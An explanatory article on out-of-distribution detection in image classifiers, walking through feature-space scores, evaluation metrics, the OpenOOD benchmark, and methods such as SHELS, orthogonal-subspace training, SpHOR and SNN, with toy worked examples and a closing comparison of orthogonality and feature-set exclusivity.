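# Feature-Space Separation of Known and Unseen Classes in Out-of-Distribution Detection

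## How a classifier represents classes and how unseen ones are flagged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The inputs to be detected are mostly pictures of things not on that list. Many detection methods use the network's internal activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it computes a label. Researchers disagree about how far apart the activations of known and unseen classes must be for these methods to work.

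A classifier trained only on pictures of cats and trucks can output only those two labels, so it will mislabel a picture of a dog. Since a dog has more in common with a cat than with a truck, the output will probably be "cat", possibly with a probability close to 1. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier for cars and trucks may even confidently label a dog a truck, if the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match something about the dog.

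### From picture to label

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe a classifier as an encoder followed by a linear head. The encoder turns a picture x into a list of numbers h, the feature vector, with one entry for the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer. The head computes a raw score for each class c, called a logit:

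z_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here w_c is a list of learned weights, b_c is a learned constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

Suppose that in a toy network with three neurons, neuron 1 responds to fur, neuron 2 to wheels and neuron 3 to a long muzzle (real neurons rarely have such tidy meanings). A class signature is the average feature vector of a class. Let the cat signature be (4, 0, 0) and the truck signature (0, 4, 0), and let the cat logit equal neuron 1 and the truck logit neuron 2. The dog picture produces the feature vector (3, 0, 4), so its logits are 3 for cat and 0 for truck. The softmax then gives "cat" a probability of e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95. A typical cat, with logits 4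 and 0, gets 0.98. The muzzle neuron is the most active for the dog picture, but it doesn't affect the label because neither logit depends on it. In real networks, too, a feature vector with more entries than there are classes can change in some directions without changing any logit.

Three measurements on feature vectors recur throughout the literature.

- The norm ‖h‖ is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The dog's norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, against 4 for a typical cat.
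- The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It depends on direction alone. Between the dog and the cat signature it is 12/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and between the dog and the truck signature it is 0. The cat and truck signatures also have cosine 0, which makes them orthogonal.
- The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of it that lies within a chosen set of directions.

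Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier write the projection as ĥ = PPᵀ(h − μ) + μ, where μ is the average of all training features and the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors, usually the few directions along which training features vary most. In the toy network, those directions span the plane of neurons 1 and 2. The dog projects to (3, 0, 0), and its residual, the part outside the plane, is (0, 0, 4), which has length 4. A typical cat or truck has no residual.

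### What the detector has to detect

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean "more familiar", the detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold and flags the rest as OOD. The threshold normally comes from in-distribution (ID) data (data like the training set), because examples of the unseen classes are not available in advance.

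Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *OpenOOD v1.5* that earlier work had not formally defined "out-of-distribution" (OOD), and they gave a definition. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if most of its probability mass lies where the in-distribution (ID) has almost none. The definition applies to pictures and labels jointly. A car is OOD for a set of labelled animals because a car picture with the label "car" never occurs in that set. An unseen class therefore need not look unusual to be OOD. A dog photographed to look very much like a cat is still OOD for the cat–truck classifier, although the detector receives only the picture.

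Semantic shift is the arrival of new classes. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the pictures change, through blur, bad weather or a switch from photographs to drawings. A good classifier should still label a blurry cat as a cat. Zhang and colleagues tested this with full-spectrum detection, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the inputs that a detector should accept. All the approaches they tried performed much worse on this than on the standard task. A model should usually tolerate covariate shift, but Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mention medical image classification as an exception, where it may be right to reject anything that departs from the training conditions.

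Open-set recognition and novelty detection are closely related to OOD detection but have separate histories. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and reject everything else, which for ordinary classification is the same problem as OOD detection. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that thresholding the softmax probability helped deep networks somewhat with this but did not solve it. The differences between the two fields that Yang and colleagues list are largely matters of custom. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for instance treating six of the ten MNIST handwritten digits as known and four as unseen, while OOD researchers take one whole dataset as known and draw the unseen classes from others. Open-set researchers also discourage extra training data, which excludes outlier exposure (training with a stand-in set of OOD examples),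 and OOD detection covers a wider range of tasks. Novelty detection only has to separate new inputs from known ones and need not identify which known class an input belongs to.

The meaning of a detection result depends on whether the unseen classes come from the same dataset as the known classes or from a different one. Two halves of one dataset share their cameras, resolution and style, so a detector can only use differences between the classes. Images from another dataset may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to their class. Zhang and colleagues left out two older test sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because visible image artefacts made detection trivial.

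### Grading a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of the two main measures of OOD detection. It is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Suppose three known-class pictures score 9, 7 and 4, and three unseen-class pictures score 6, 3 and 1. The known picture scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Random guessing gives 50%.

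FPR95 is the share of unseen-class inputs a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. With 20 known-class pictures, the threshold must accept 19. If that threshold is a score of 4, and 3 of 10 unseen-class pictures score 4 or more, the FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses this convention, which counts known-class inputs as the positives. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives instead, so their FPR95 is the share of known-class inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. FPR95 values from the two conventions are not comparable, but AUROC is the same under both.

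### Four baseline scores

The simplest detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score on a network that is already trained. In the formulas below, μ_c is the signature of class c, and S is the covariance matrix, which measures how widely features scatter around their class signatures. For the last row, the toy network's features have a variance of 1 along the fur and wheel neurons and 0.25 along the muzzle neuron.

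| Score | Formula | Typical cat (4, 0, 0) | Dog (3, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_c p_c | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Maximum logit | max_c z_c | 4 | 3 |
| Energy score | log Σ_c exp(z_c) | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| Mahalanobis score | max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | 0 | −65 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability as a score for detecting such examples. They did not think the probability could be trusted as a measure of confidence, because a digit classifier fed random noise gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. But detection depends only on how inputs rank, and a real digit chosen at random scored higher than a noise image chosen at random about nine times in ten.

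The ranking is less reliable when many known classes look alike. Given a picture of one dog breed, a classifier may divide the probability among several breeds, so the maximum is low even though the breed is known. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore used the largest logit before the softmax. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten fairly distinct classes, the change made little difference (an average AUROC of 90.2% against 90.1%). With a classifier for the 365 scene types of Places365, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%.

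Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score, which is the negative of what physicists call free energy. They object that the softmax discards the overall height of the logits. Logits of (3, 0) and (13, 10) give the same probabilities, but their energy scores are 3.05 and 13.05. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number had softmax maxima of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD test sets, the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 51% with the softmax maximum to 33% with the energy score. One of the six was the resized LSUN set that Zhang and colleagues later rejected, so the average overstates how well both scores perform. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and on the house numbers it fell slightly even as FPR95 improved, which is a reason to report both measures.

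These three scores differ in how they treat r = log Σ_k exp(z_k − z_max), which grows as the other logits approach the largest one, z_max. The energy score is z_max + r, the maximum logit is z_max, and the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability is −r. Strong runner-up classes therefore make an input look more familiar under the energy score and less familiar under the softmax score. Which of the three works best varies by network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), it was the softmax score on a ResNet-50d, the energy score on a MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer.

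None of the three scores can detect the dog's muzzle, because it doesn't affect the logits. The Mahalanobis score can, because it measures the distance from the feature vector to the nearest class signature, giving more weight to directions in which known classes vary little. The dog differs from the cat signature by (−1, 0, 4), so the squared distance is 1/1 + 16/0.25 = 65, almost all of it from the muzzle neuron.

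In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) justified this score by observing that class probabilities have exactly the softmax form if each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud in feature space and all the clouds have the same shape. Features of other shapes can yield the same probabilities, so a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues therefore checked the assumption indirectly and found that labelling pictures by the nearest signature was about as accurate as using the softmax. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as OOD, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for the softmax baseline.

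### The OpenOOD ImageNet benchmark

Results like these are hard to compare when every paper chooses its own test sets. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, fixes the choice. Its largest setting takes as known the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs. Another 45,000 ImageNet pictures serve as the known-class test inputs and 5,000 are reserved for tuning. The unseen classes come from five collections in two groups:

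- Near-OOD: SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 pictures that its makers selected by hand.
- Far-OOD: iNaturalist (photographs of living things), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and OpenImage-O (pictures from the general collection Open Images).

Detectors with adjustable settings may use a separate set of 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O for tuning. Some earlier researchers tuned on the test data, which made their results look better than they were.

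"Near" and "far" suggest how closely a test set resembles the known classes. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues did sort the test sets by content, labeling other everyday objects near and digits, textures and scenes far. They judged this too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted those test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD group partly by construction, and this result does not alone prove that resemblance is the cause. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid the circularity by measuring distances between datasets with CLIP, a separate model that relates images to text. With this method, the same OOD set can change groups when the known data changes. For example, house numbers are at middle distance from CIFAR-10 and far from Tiny ImageNet.

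*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tests 18 post-hoc detectors on the benchmark and describes far-OOD detection as mature and near-OOD detection as still weak.

### What has to differ

The dog's feature vector (3, 0, 4) differs from the cat signature (4, 0, 0) in more than one way, and there are four main views on which differences a detector needs and can rely on.

Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2022) argue in *SHELS* that training should give each known class its own set of high-level features, so that an unseen class can be recognized by a combination of features that matches none of these sets.

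Subspace detectors such as ViM and NECO are based on the assumption that the features of unseen inputs fall largely outside the few directions that the known classes occupy. NECO was inspired by neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink towards a single point late in training.

Another view assumes less. It holds that unseen inputs can be detected without a new direction, because they activate the familiar features more weakly. In the example, the unseen dog scores 3 for fur, while the known cat scores 4.

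Li and colleagues doubt that feature-space separation can be relied on to flag unseen classes. A network trained on cats and trucks need not develop a neuron that detects muzzles, and without one, a furry enough dog would have the same feature vector as a cat.

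## The view that each class should have its own set of features

The idea of describing a class by its own set of features comes from psychology. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned the practice of treating objects as points in a space and similarity as closeness between them. He described each object as a collection of features, and similarity as the result of matching one collection against another. The psychologist C. M. Aguilar writes Tversky's formula, the contrast model, as

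S(A, B) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B is the set of features that both objects have, A − B is the features only A has, and B − A is the features only B has. The function f measures the importance of a set, for example by its number of features, and θ, α and β are weights.

Gummadi and colleagues built this idea into a neural network with SHELS (Sparse High-level-Exclusive, Low-level-Shared). They illustrate it with a child who lives with a dalmatian and knows dogs as medium-sized animals with four legs, fur, a tail and black and white spots. The child also knows horses as large animals with four legs, fur and a tail. The child then meets a cow, a large animal with four legs, a tail and spots. The child knows each of these features, but not an animal that combines them. The child may call the cow a horse at first, and needs a parent's correction to form a new category.

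The contrast model gives the same result. Let f count features, with θ = 1 and α = β = ½. The cow and the horse share three features (four legs, tail, large size), and each has one that the other lacks, so their similarity is 3 − ½ − ½ = 2. The cow and the dog also share three, but the cow has one feature of its own and the dog has two, so their similarity is 1.5. The horse is therefore the closest match. But a horse compared with the horse set would score 4, so a threshold of 3 would accept horses and flag the cow.

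Gummadi and colleagues call two sets S and T exclusive if each contains something the other lacks:

S − T ≠ ∅ and T − S ≠ ∅

A collection of sets is exclusive if every pair in it is exclusive. Exclusive sets may overlap, as the dog and horse sets do, but none may contain another. Otherwise, a detector can confuse two classes. If the child had also noticed fur on the cow, the cow would have every feature on the horse list, plus spots, and a detector that only checked for horse features would accept it as a horse.

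The argument for training a network to give each class its own features is that ordinary training doesn't require it. A standard classifier only has to tell its known classes apart, and Gummadi and colleagues describe the resulting features as redundant and correlated. An unseen class can then activate enough shared neurons to resemble a known one. If each known class has a distinctive set of features, an unseen input has to reproduce a whole set to be mistaken for a known class, which is less likely to happen by chance. This training also needs no examples of unseen classes.

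### How SHELS works

In SHELS, a class's feature set is the set of neurons in the last hidden layer that are active for it. To make these sets exclusive, Gummadi and colleagues train the network towards orthogonal feature vectors, which is a stricter condition than their definition requires. They do this by replacing each class's logit with the cosine between the feature vector h and the class's weights w_c. Doubling every activation doesn't change the cosine, so the network can only improve its scores by changing which neurons are active and in what proportions.

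Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) had already used cosine training for OOD detection in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, multiplying the cosines by a scale factor before the softmax. Their detector did not need tuning on OOD examples. It was slightly less accurate on known classes, so they proposed running a standard network alongside it for classification. Gummadi and colleagues leave out the scale factor, and they found that this seemingly minor change fundamentally altered the features.

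A calculation suggests that training on raw cosines, without a scale factor, keeps pushing classes apart long after the network labels them correctly. Suppose there are five classes, and a picture's feature vector has cosine 1 with its own class and 0.6 with the other four. With a scale factor of 20, the softmax already gives the correct class a probability above 0.998, so pushing the classes further apart would barely reduce the loss. Without the scale factor, the probability is only 0.27, and it rises to 0.40 if the other four cosines fall to 0.

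The lower layers instead use a penalty called group sparsity, which adds the length of each neuron's vector of outgoing weights to the training loss. Because the penalty applies to these weights as a group, it tends to push them all to zero together, which removes the neuron. The penalty has full strength in the first layer and falls to zero in the last. In a five-layer network, its relative strengths would be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

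Group sparsity is meant for continual learning, in which a network learns new classes one after another without forgetting the old ones. The removed neurons can learn later classes. Group sparsity does not help detection. When Gummadi and colleagues strengthened the penalty, both detection and accuracy on known classes got worse, and they settled on a low overall weight of 0.001.

After training, detection takes four steps.

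1. For each known class, compute the score s_c = w_c · h on the training pictures that the network labels correctly. Training has aligned w_c with the class signature, so the score measures how strongly a picture matches that signature.
2. Set a threshold for the class at the mean of these scores minus one standard deviation.
3. For a new input, compute all the scores and find the class with the highest.
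4. If that score exceeds the class's threshold, output the class. Otherwise, flag the input as novel.

The network trains on cosines but detects with unnormalised scores. Gummadi and colleagues explain that dividing by the length of the feature vector can amplify tiny activations. In the toy network of the previous section, where the cat weights are (1, 0, 0), an input that barely activates the fur neuron has the feature vector (0.1, 0, 0). Its cosine with the cat weights is 1, the maximum, but its unnormalised score is 0.1, far below that of any cat.

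This choice makes SHELS better at detecting missing familiar features than additional unfamiliar ones, even though Tversky's account includes both. Unless a class has negative weights for a neuron, activity in that neuron cannot lower the class's score. Suppose the scores of training cats average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the threshold is 3.5. The dog, at (3, 0, 4), scores 3 and is correctly rejected, but only because its fur activation is weak. A furrier dog at (4, 0, 4) would score 4 and pass as a cat, although its cosine of 0.71 would have been low enough to reject it.

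### Are the feature sets really separate?

Gummadi and colleagues measured exclusivity on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. For two classes, they divided the number of neurons active for exactly one of them by the number active for at least one. A value of 0 means that the same neurons are active for both classes, and 1 means that no neuron is active for both.

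They trained three kinds of network on the same five classes: pullover, coat, bag, dress and boot. With a standard last layer, the values for the ten pairs of classes ranged from about 0.57 to 0.76. With scaled cosines, most pairs reached at least 0.95, but coat reached only 0.74 with pullover and 0.76 with dress. With raw cosines, every pair reached 1.0. Averages over ten random draws of five classes gave the same ranking.

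The raw cosines clearly separate the classes, including garments that look alike. But a score of 1.0 means that two classes share no active neurons, which is much stricter than the definition of exclusive sets. Two classes with ten active neurons each, four of them shared, would score 12/16 = 0.75, and each would still have six neurons that the other lacks. The standard network's feature sets may therefore have been exclusive already. Gummadi and colleagues also tried a penalty on individual neurons shared between classes, and they preferred cosine training partly because it requires only distinct sets. In their measurements, however, cosine training left no shared neurons.

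Exclusivity was measured only on FashionMNIST, in a layer with just 256 neurons for five classes. The measurement covered only known classes, so it does not show which neurons an unseen class activates.

### Detection results

Gummadi and colleagues ran their detection experiments on FashionMNIST, MNIST, CIFAR-10, house numbers and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They used mostly small networks with six convolutional layers and repeated every experiment ten times. They compared SHELS with the scaled-cosine method of Techapanurak and colleagues, which they considered the best available detector. The features of this baseline network were already partly separated, so the comparison does not show how much SHELS gains over an ordinary classifier. The comparison also changes both the training and the detection score, so any gain is hard to attribute to exclusivity alone.

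In the easier experiments, the unseen classes came from a different dataset. With MNIST digits as known and FashionMNIST clothing as unseen, SHELS reached an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.94 for the baseline. With the roles reversed, SHELS reached 0.88 and the baseline 0.77. Across eight such pairings, SHELS was significantly better in four and significantly worse, by one point, in one.

In the harder experiments, known and unseen classes came from the same dataset, and each repetition drew a new set of known classes. The arrows in the table point from the scaled-cosine baseline to SHELS.

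| Dataset (known / unseen classes) | AUROC | Unseen inputs flagged | Known inputs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (5 / 5) | 0.91 → 0.96 | 78% → 98% | 93% → 85% |
| Traffic signs (23 / 20) | 0.81 → 0.88 | 76% → 81% | 89% → 84% |
| House numbers (5 / 5) | 0.80 → 0.82 | 52% → 69% | 87% → 79% |
| FashionMNIST (5 / 5) | 0.74 → 0.79 | 44% → 65% | 84% → 78% |
| CIFAR-10 (5 / 5) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 53% → 60% | 68% → 67% |

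SHELS flagged more unseen inputs on every dataset, but it labelled fewer known inputs correctly. The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, improved significantly only on MNIST and the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the only set of ordinary photographs of objects, SHELS was barely better than the baseline, and both performed poorly. The gain on FashionMNIST was not significant either, although it is the dataset where the known classes had become perfectly separate.

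Gummadi and colleagues also tested whether SHELS could detect new classes and then learn them. Starting with four known FashionMNIST classes, SHELS detected and learned three new ones, one after another. A system based on the Mahalanobis distance missed two of the three. Gummadi and colleagues attribute the misses to features that the new garments share with known ones, which place them too close to a known class to detect by distance.

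### How much depends on the threshold

Much of the lost accuracy on known classes comes from SHELS's threshold, which is set one standard deviation below each class's mean score. If the scores of a class follow a bell curve, about 16% of them fall below this threshold. SHELS rejects those inputs even when it has identified the class correctly, so its accuracy can hardly exceed about 84%. Its accuracy on MNIST was close to that, although the digits are otherwise easy to classify.

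Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, replaced the fixed rule with a threshold of μ_c − ησ_c, where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for class c. To choose η without any unseen classes, they left out one known class at a time, trained on the rest and searched for the value that best separated the omitted class. They then averaged the results.

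On MNIST with five known digits, the search raised η from 1 to about 2.1. Accuracy on known digits rose from 85% to 97%, but the share of unseen digits flagged fell from 97% to 81%. A version of the search that gave more weight to balancing the two set η to about 1.6, which gave 93% accuracy on known digits and flagged 91% of unseen ones. SHELS can thus recover most of the accuracy it loses on MNIST, but it then misses more unseen digits.

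A more serious problem was that detection worsened as the network learned more digits. With the original threshold, it flagged 97% of unseen digits when it had five known classes, 51% with six and 23% with nine. With nine known classes, even a threshold chosen with access to the unseen digit to maximise total accuracy caught only 32%. Accuracy on the known digits had also fallen, from 85% to 58%. Gummadi and colleagues had expected the network to keep its classes orthogonal as it learned new ones, so that it could still detect unseen classes. These results suggest that the separation deteriorates, since a better threshold could not restore detection.

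### One line for each class

SHELS encourages orthogonal features but lets the network learn their directions. Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, fixed the directions before training by giving each class a frozen weight vector orthogonal to all the others. The network was trained to place each image's feature vector along the line for its class. They computed class probabilities from the absolute value of the cosine between the feature vector and each weight vector, because a vector and its negative lie on the same line.

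Their argument is that a line takes up no volume in a space of many dimensions, so a random vector has no chance of falling exactly on one. They support it with a bound on the error of telling a known class from OOD inputs when both have Gaussian features:

p_error ≤ √(p_i p_o) · e^(−B)

B = ⅛ Δᵀ M⁻¹ Δ + ½ log( det M / √(det Σ_i · det Σ_o) )

Here p_i and p_o are the shares of known and OOD inputs, Δ is the difference between their mean feature vectors, Σ_i and Σ_o are their covariance matrices, and M is the average of the two matrices. A larger B means a smaller possible error. The first term grows as the means move apart, and the second can grow even when the means are identical, if the known class is much more compact than the OOD inputs.

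Suppose both groups are equally common and have the same mean in two dimensions. The OOD features have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, while the known class has a standard deviation of 1 along its line and 0.01 across it. The second term is ½ log 50, or about 1.96, and the bound on the error is about 7%. If the known class also had a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, the bound would be 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

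The weak point is the assumption that OOD inputs have random feature vectors. The features of a real unseen class are not random, because they come from a network that has learned to place every training picture on one of a few lines. If the network also places dogs, an unseen class, on the cat line, making the line thinner will not help detect them. Zaeemzadeh and colleagues allow for this case in principle, since their bound guarantees no separation when known and unseen classes have the same feature distribution. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

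At test time, the detector measures the angle between a picture's feature vector and the nearest class line, which is estimated from the training features. About 98% of CIFAR-10 pictures lay within two degrees of a line. The detector repeats the measurement with 50 slightly different versions of the network's weights, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling, and scores each picture by the share of versions in which the angle is small enough.

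With CIFAR-10 as the known data and cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet as OOD, the AUROC rose from 92.9% for the maximum softmax probability to 98.1%. With CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it rose from 82.0% to 88.6%. Two of the four OOD sets were resized sets that Zhang and colleagues later excluded from OpenOOD because of visible artefacts. The gains varied more on videos of human actions, where known and unseen classes came from the same dataset. The AUROC rose from 66.0% to 75.7% on one collection and from 59.7% to 61.9% on another.

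Zaeemzadeh and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately and together, using CIFAR-10 and resized Tiny ImageNet. An ordinary network measured by angle reached an AUROC of 95.2%. Training with orthogonal lines alone raised this to 95.9%, sampling alone raised it to 96.3%, and the two together raised it to 98.5%. Without the requirement that the lines be orthogonal, the combination reached 96.8%, so orthogonality added 1.7 points when sampling was in use. Accuracy on known classes dropped only from 96.0% to 95.4%, a much smaller loss than most of those reported for SHELS. The geometry helped, but mostly when the detector also measured how much an input's angle varied between versions of the network.

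A detector can also compare directions without training classes to be orthogonal. *Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wilson, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) combines activations from several layers into one long vector per class and flags an input if its vector is at a large angle to every class vector. The method works on networks trained in the usual way as well as on those trained to place each class along its own line.

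### Orthogonal classes on a sphere

*SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) applies orthogonality to classes that are hard to tell apart. If a network relies on attributes that many classes share, such as background or texture, an unseen class with the same attributes will be close to a known one in feature space. *SpHOR* therefore aims to give each class its own subspace of features, and treats the regions between these subspaces as space for unknown inputs.

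SpHOR trains the network in two stages. In the first, it scales every feature vector to length 1, which places it on a sphere, and pulls it towards a direction that represents its class. These class directions are themselves learned, and an extra term in the loss keeps them apart:

R = log [ average over i ≠ j of exp( (μ_i · μ_j)² / τ ) ]

Here μ_i and μ_j are the directions of two classes and τ is a constant. Because the term squares the dot product, it is smallest when the directions are orthogonal and penalises directions that point away from each other as well as ones that point the same way. In the second stage, SpHOR freezes the network and trains an ordinary classifier on features at their original length, because the length carries information about how certain the network is. SHELS similarly uses direction alone for training and restores length for detection.

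Bahavan and colleagues tested SpHOR on birds, cars and aircraft, with unseen species and models sorted into easy and hard groups by their similarity to the known ones. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and the maximum logit as the score, SpHOR reached an AUROC of 91.7% on easy birds and 83.3% on hard ones, compared with 86.2% and 78.0% for a standard classifier trained with comparable augmentation. SpHOR was also more accurate on the known classes of all three datasets, so separating the classes did not reduce accuracy here.

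The orthogonality term contributed little to this. When Bahavan and colleagues removed it, the AUROC on the hard groups rose slightly, from 83.3% to 83.6% for birds, from 83.1% to 83.3% for cars and from 81.1% to 82.3% for aircraft. In networks trained from scratch, the term raised AUROC by 2.3 points on hard birds and 0.3 on hard cars, but lowered it by 1.1 on hard aircraft. The term may have had little effect because the classes were already well separated. In the networks trained from scratch, the average angle between class means was 77 to 81 degrees without the term, and the term increased it by only one to four degrees.

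Mixup and label smoothing made a larger difference. Mixup trains the network on blends of two pictures, with labels blended to match, and label smoothing moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes. Adding both to the first stage raised the average AUROC from 86.9% to 93.0% on the easy groups and from 79.4% to 83.2% on the hard ones. Blended pictures train the network on inputs that belong to no single class, which orthogonality between known classes does not do.

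Other researchers have changed what they separate. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives a low-dimensional subspace from labels that the network generates during training, without forcing features into unrelated subspaces. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) learns one subspace for all the known data and another for a stand-in set of outliers, and encourages the two to be orthogonal by penalising overlap. An ordinary classification loss keeps the known classes distinguishable, so they need not be orthogonal to one another.

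### Shared neurons and larger datasets

A class can have its own set of neurons even if it shares every neuron in that set with other classes. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, trained networks in which each class's score uses only the neurons that contribute most to it. For example, the laptop class might depend on features for a keyboard and a screen, and the television class on the same screen feature and one for a remote control.

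The SNN method multiplies each activation by the class's weight for that neuron and adds up only the s largest products. Every class therefore uses the same number of neurons, so if two classes use different sets of neurons, neither set can contain the other. Such classes meet the SHELS definition of exclusivity. SNN comes closer to that definition than SHELS, which trains for orthogonality.

Ghosal and colleagues limited the neurons for a different reason. Their detector flags inputs that are far from the nearest training features, but distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because the nearest points are hardly nearer than the rest. For example, if 50,000 points are scattered at random in a cube with 2,048 dimensions, a smaller cube has to be 99.58% as wide as the full cube to contain ten of them. Training each class on its most relevant neurons should reduce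 the influence of irrelevant ones on the distance.

On CIFAR-100, SNN raised the average AUROC of nearest-neighbour detection from 85.3% to 90.8% and cut the FPR95 from 47% to 31%. Accuracy on known classes was 75.6%, against 75.1% for the standard network. With CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unseen, a harder test because the pictures are so similar, the AUROC rose from 87.9% to 89.8%. Detection was best when each class used about a quarter of the neurons, and it got worse when each used only 5%. When each of 100 classes uses a quarter of the neurons, each neuron contributes to the scores of 25 classes on average, so the classes still shared neurons extensively when detection was best.

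Ghosal and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test at ImageNet scale. They trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet-100, which has full-size images from 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On all four OOD sets, SNN outperformed nearest-neighbour detection with an ordinary network. Nobody seems to have published a test of enforced exclusivity on all 1,000 classes. The complete separation that SHELS achieved on FashionMNIST would be difficult with that many classes, because a ResNet-101 has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer, or about two per class.

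## How much stricter orthogonality is than exclusivity

Exclusivity is a relation between sets and orthogonality is a relation between vectors, so comparing them requires turning each feature vector into a set. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez include a neuron in the set if its activation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, the vector (3, 0, 4) becomes {1, 3}. Two classes are disjoint if no neuron is active for both. Exclusivity is a weaker condition, requiring only that each class have an active neuron that the other lacks.

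Gummadi and colleagues do not calculate how much stricter orthogonality is than exclusivity, but small vectors are enough to do so. Any step below without a named source is a direct calculation.

### Activations that cannot be negative

Many networks, including SHELS, pass their activations through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The dot product of two such feature vectors f and g is

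f · g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + … + f_n g_n

Two ReLU feature vectors are orthogonal exactly when no neuron is active in both. Their dot product is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero.

Exclusive sets may overlap. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) have the active sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, which are exclusive although both contain neuron 2. The vectors have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.5, so they are not orthogonal. Ghosal and colleagues describe laptop and television classes that follow this pattern and share a screen feature.

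More generally, if two classes each activate k neurons equally strongly and share s of them, their cosine is s/k. Orthogonality requires s = 0, while exclusivity allows any s up to k − 1. With ten active neurons per class, exclusive classes can have a cosine as high as 0.9. Unequal activations can raise the cosine further. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have exclusive sets of active neurons but a cosine of 0.99, so a detector that compares directions could hardly separate them.

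Orthogonality guarantees exclusivity only when it is exact. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.1, 1) have a cosine of about 0.1, but their sets of active features, {1} and {1, 2}, overlap. Raising the threshold for "active" above 0.1 makes the sets exclusive. Training usually brings classes close to orthogonality without reaching it, so whether their sets count as exclusive can depend on this threshold.

Exact orthogonality is especially demanding for class signatures, which are averages over many pictures. An average of non-negative activations is zero only if every activation is zero, so two signatures are not orthogonal if even one picture from each class activates the same neuron. Exclusivity only requires each class to have one neuron that the other class never activates.

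### Activations that can be negative

With signed activations, orthogonal classes can use exactly the same neurons. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, but they are not exclusive because both neurons are active (nonzero) in each.

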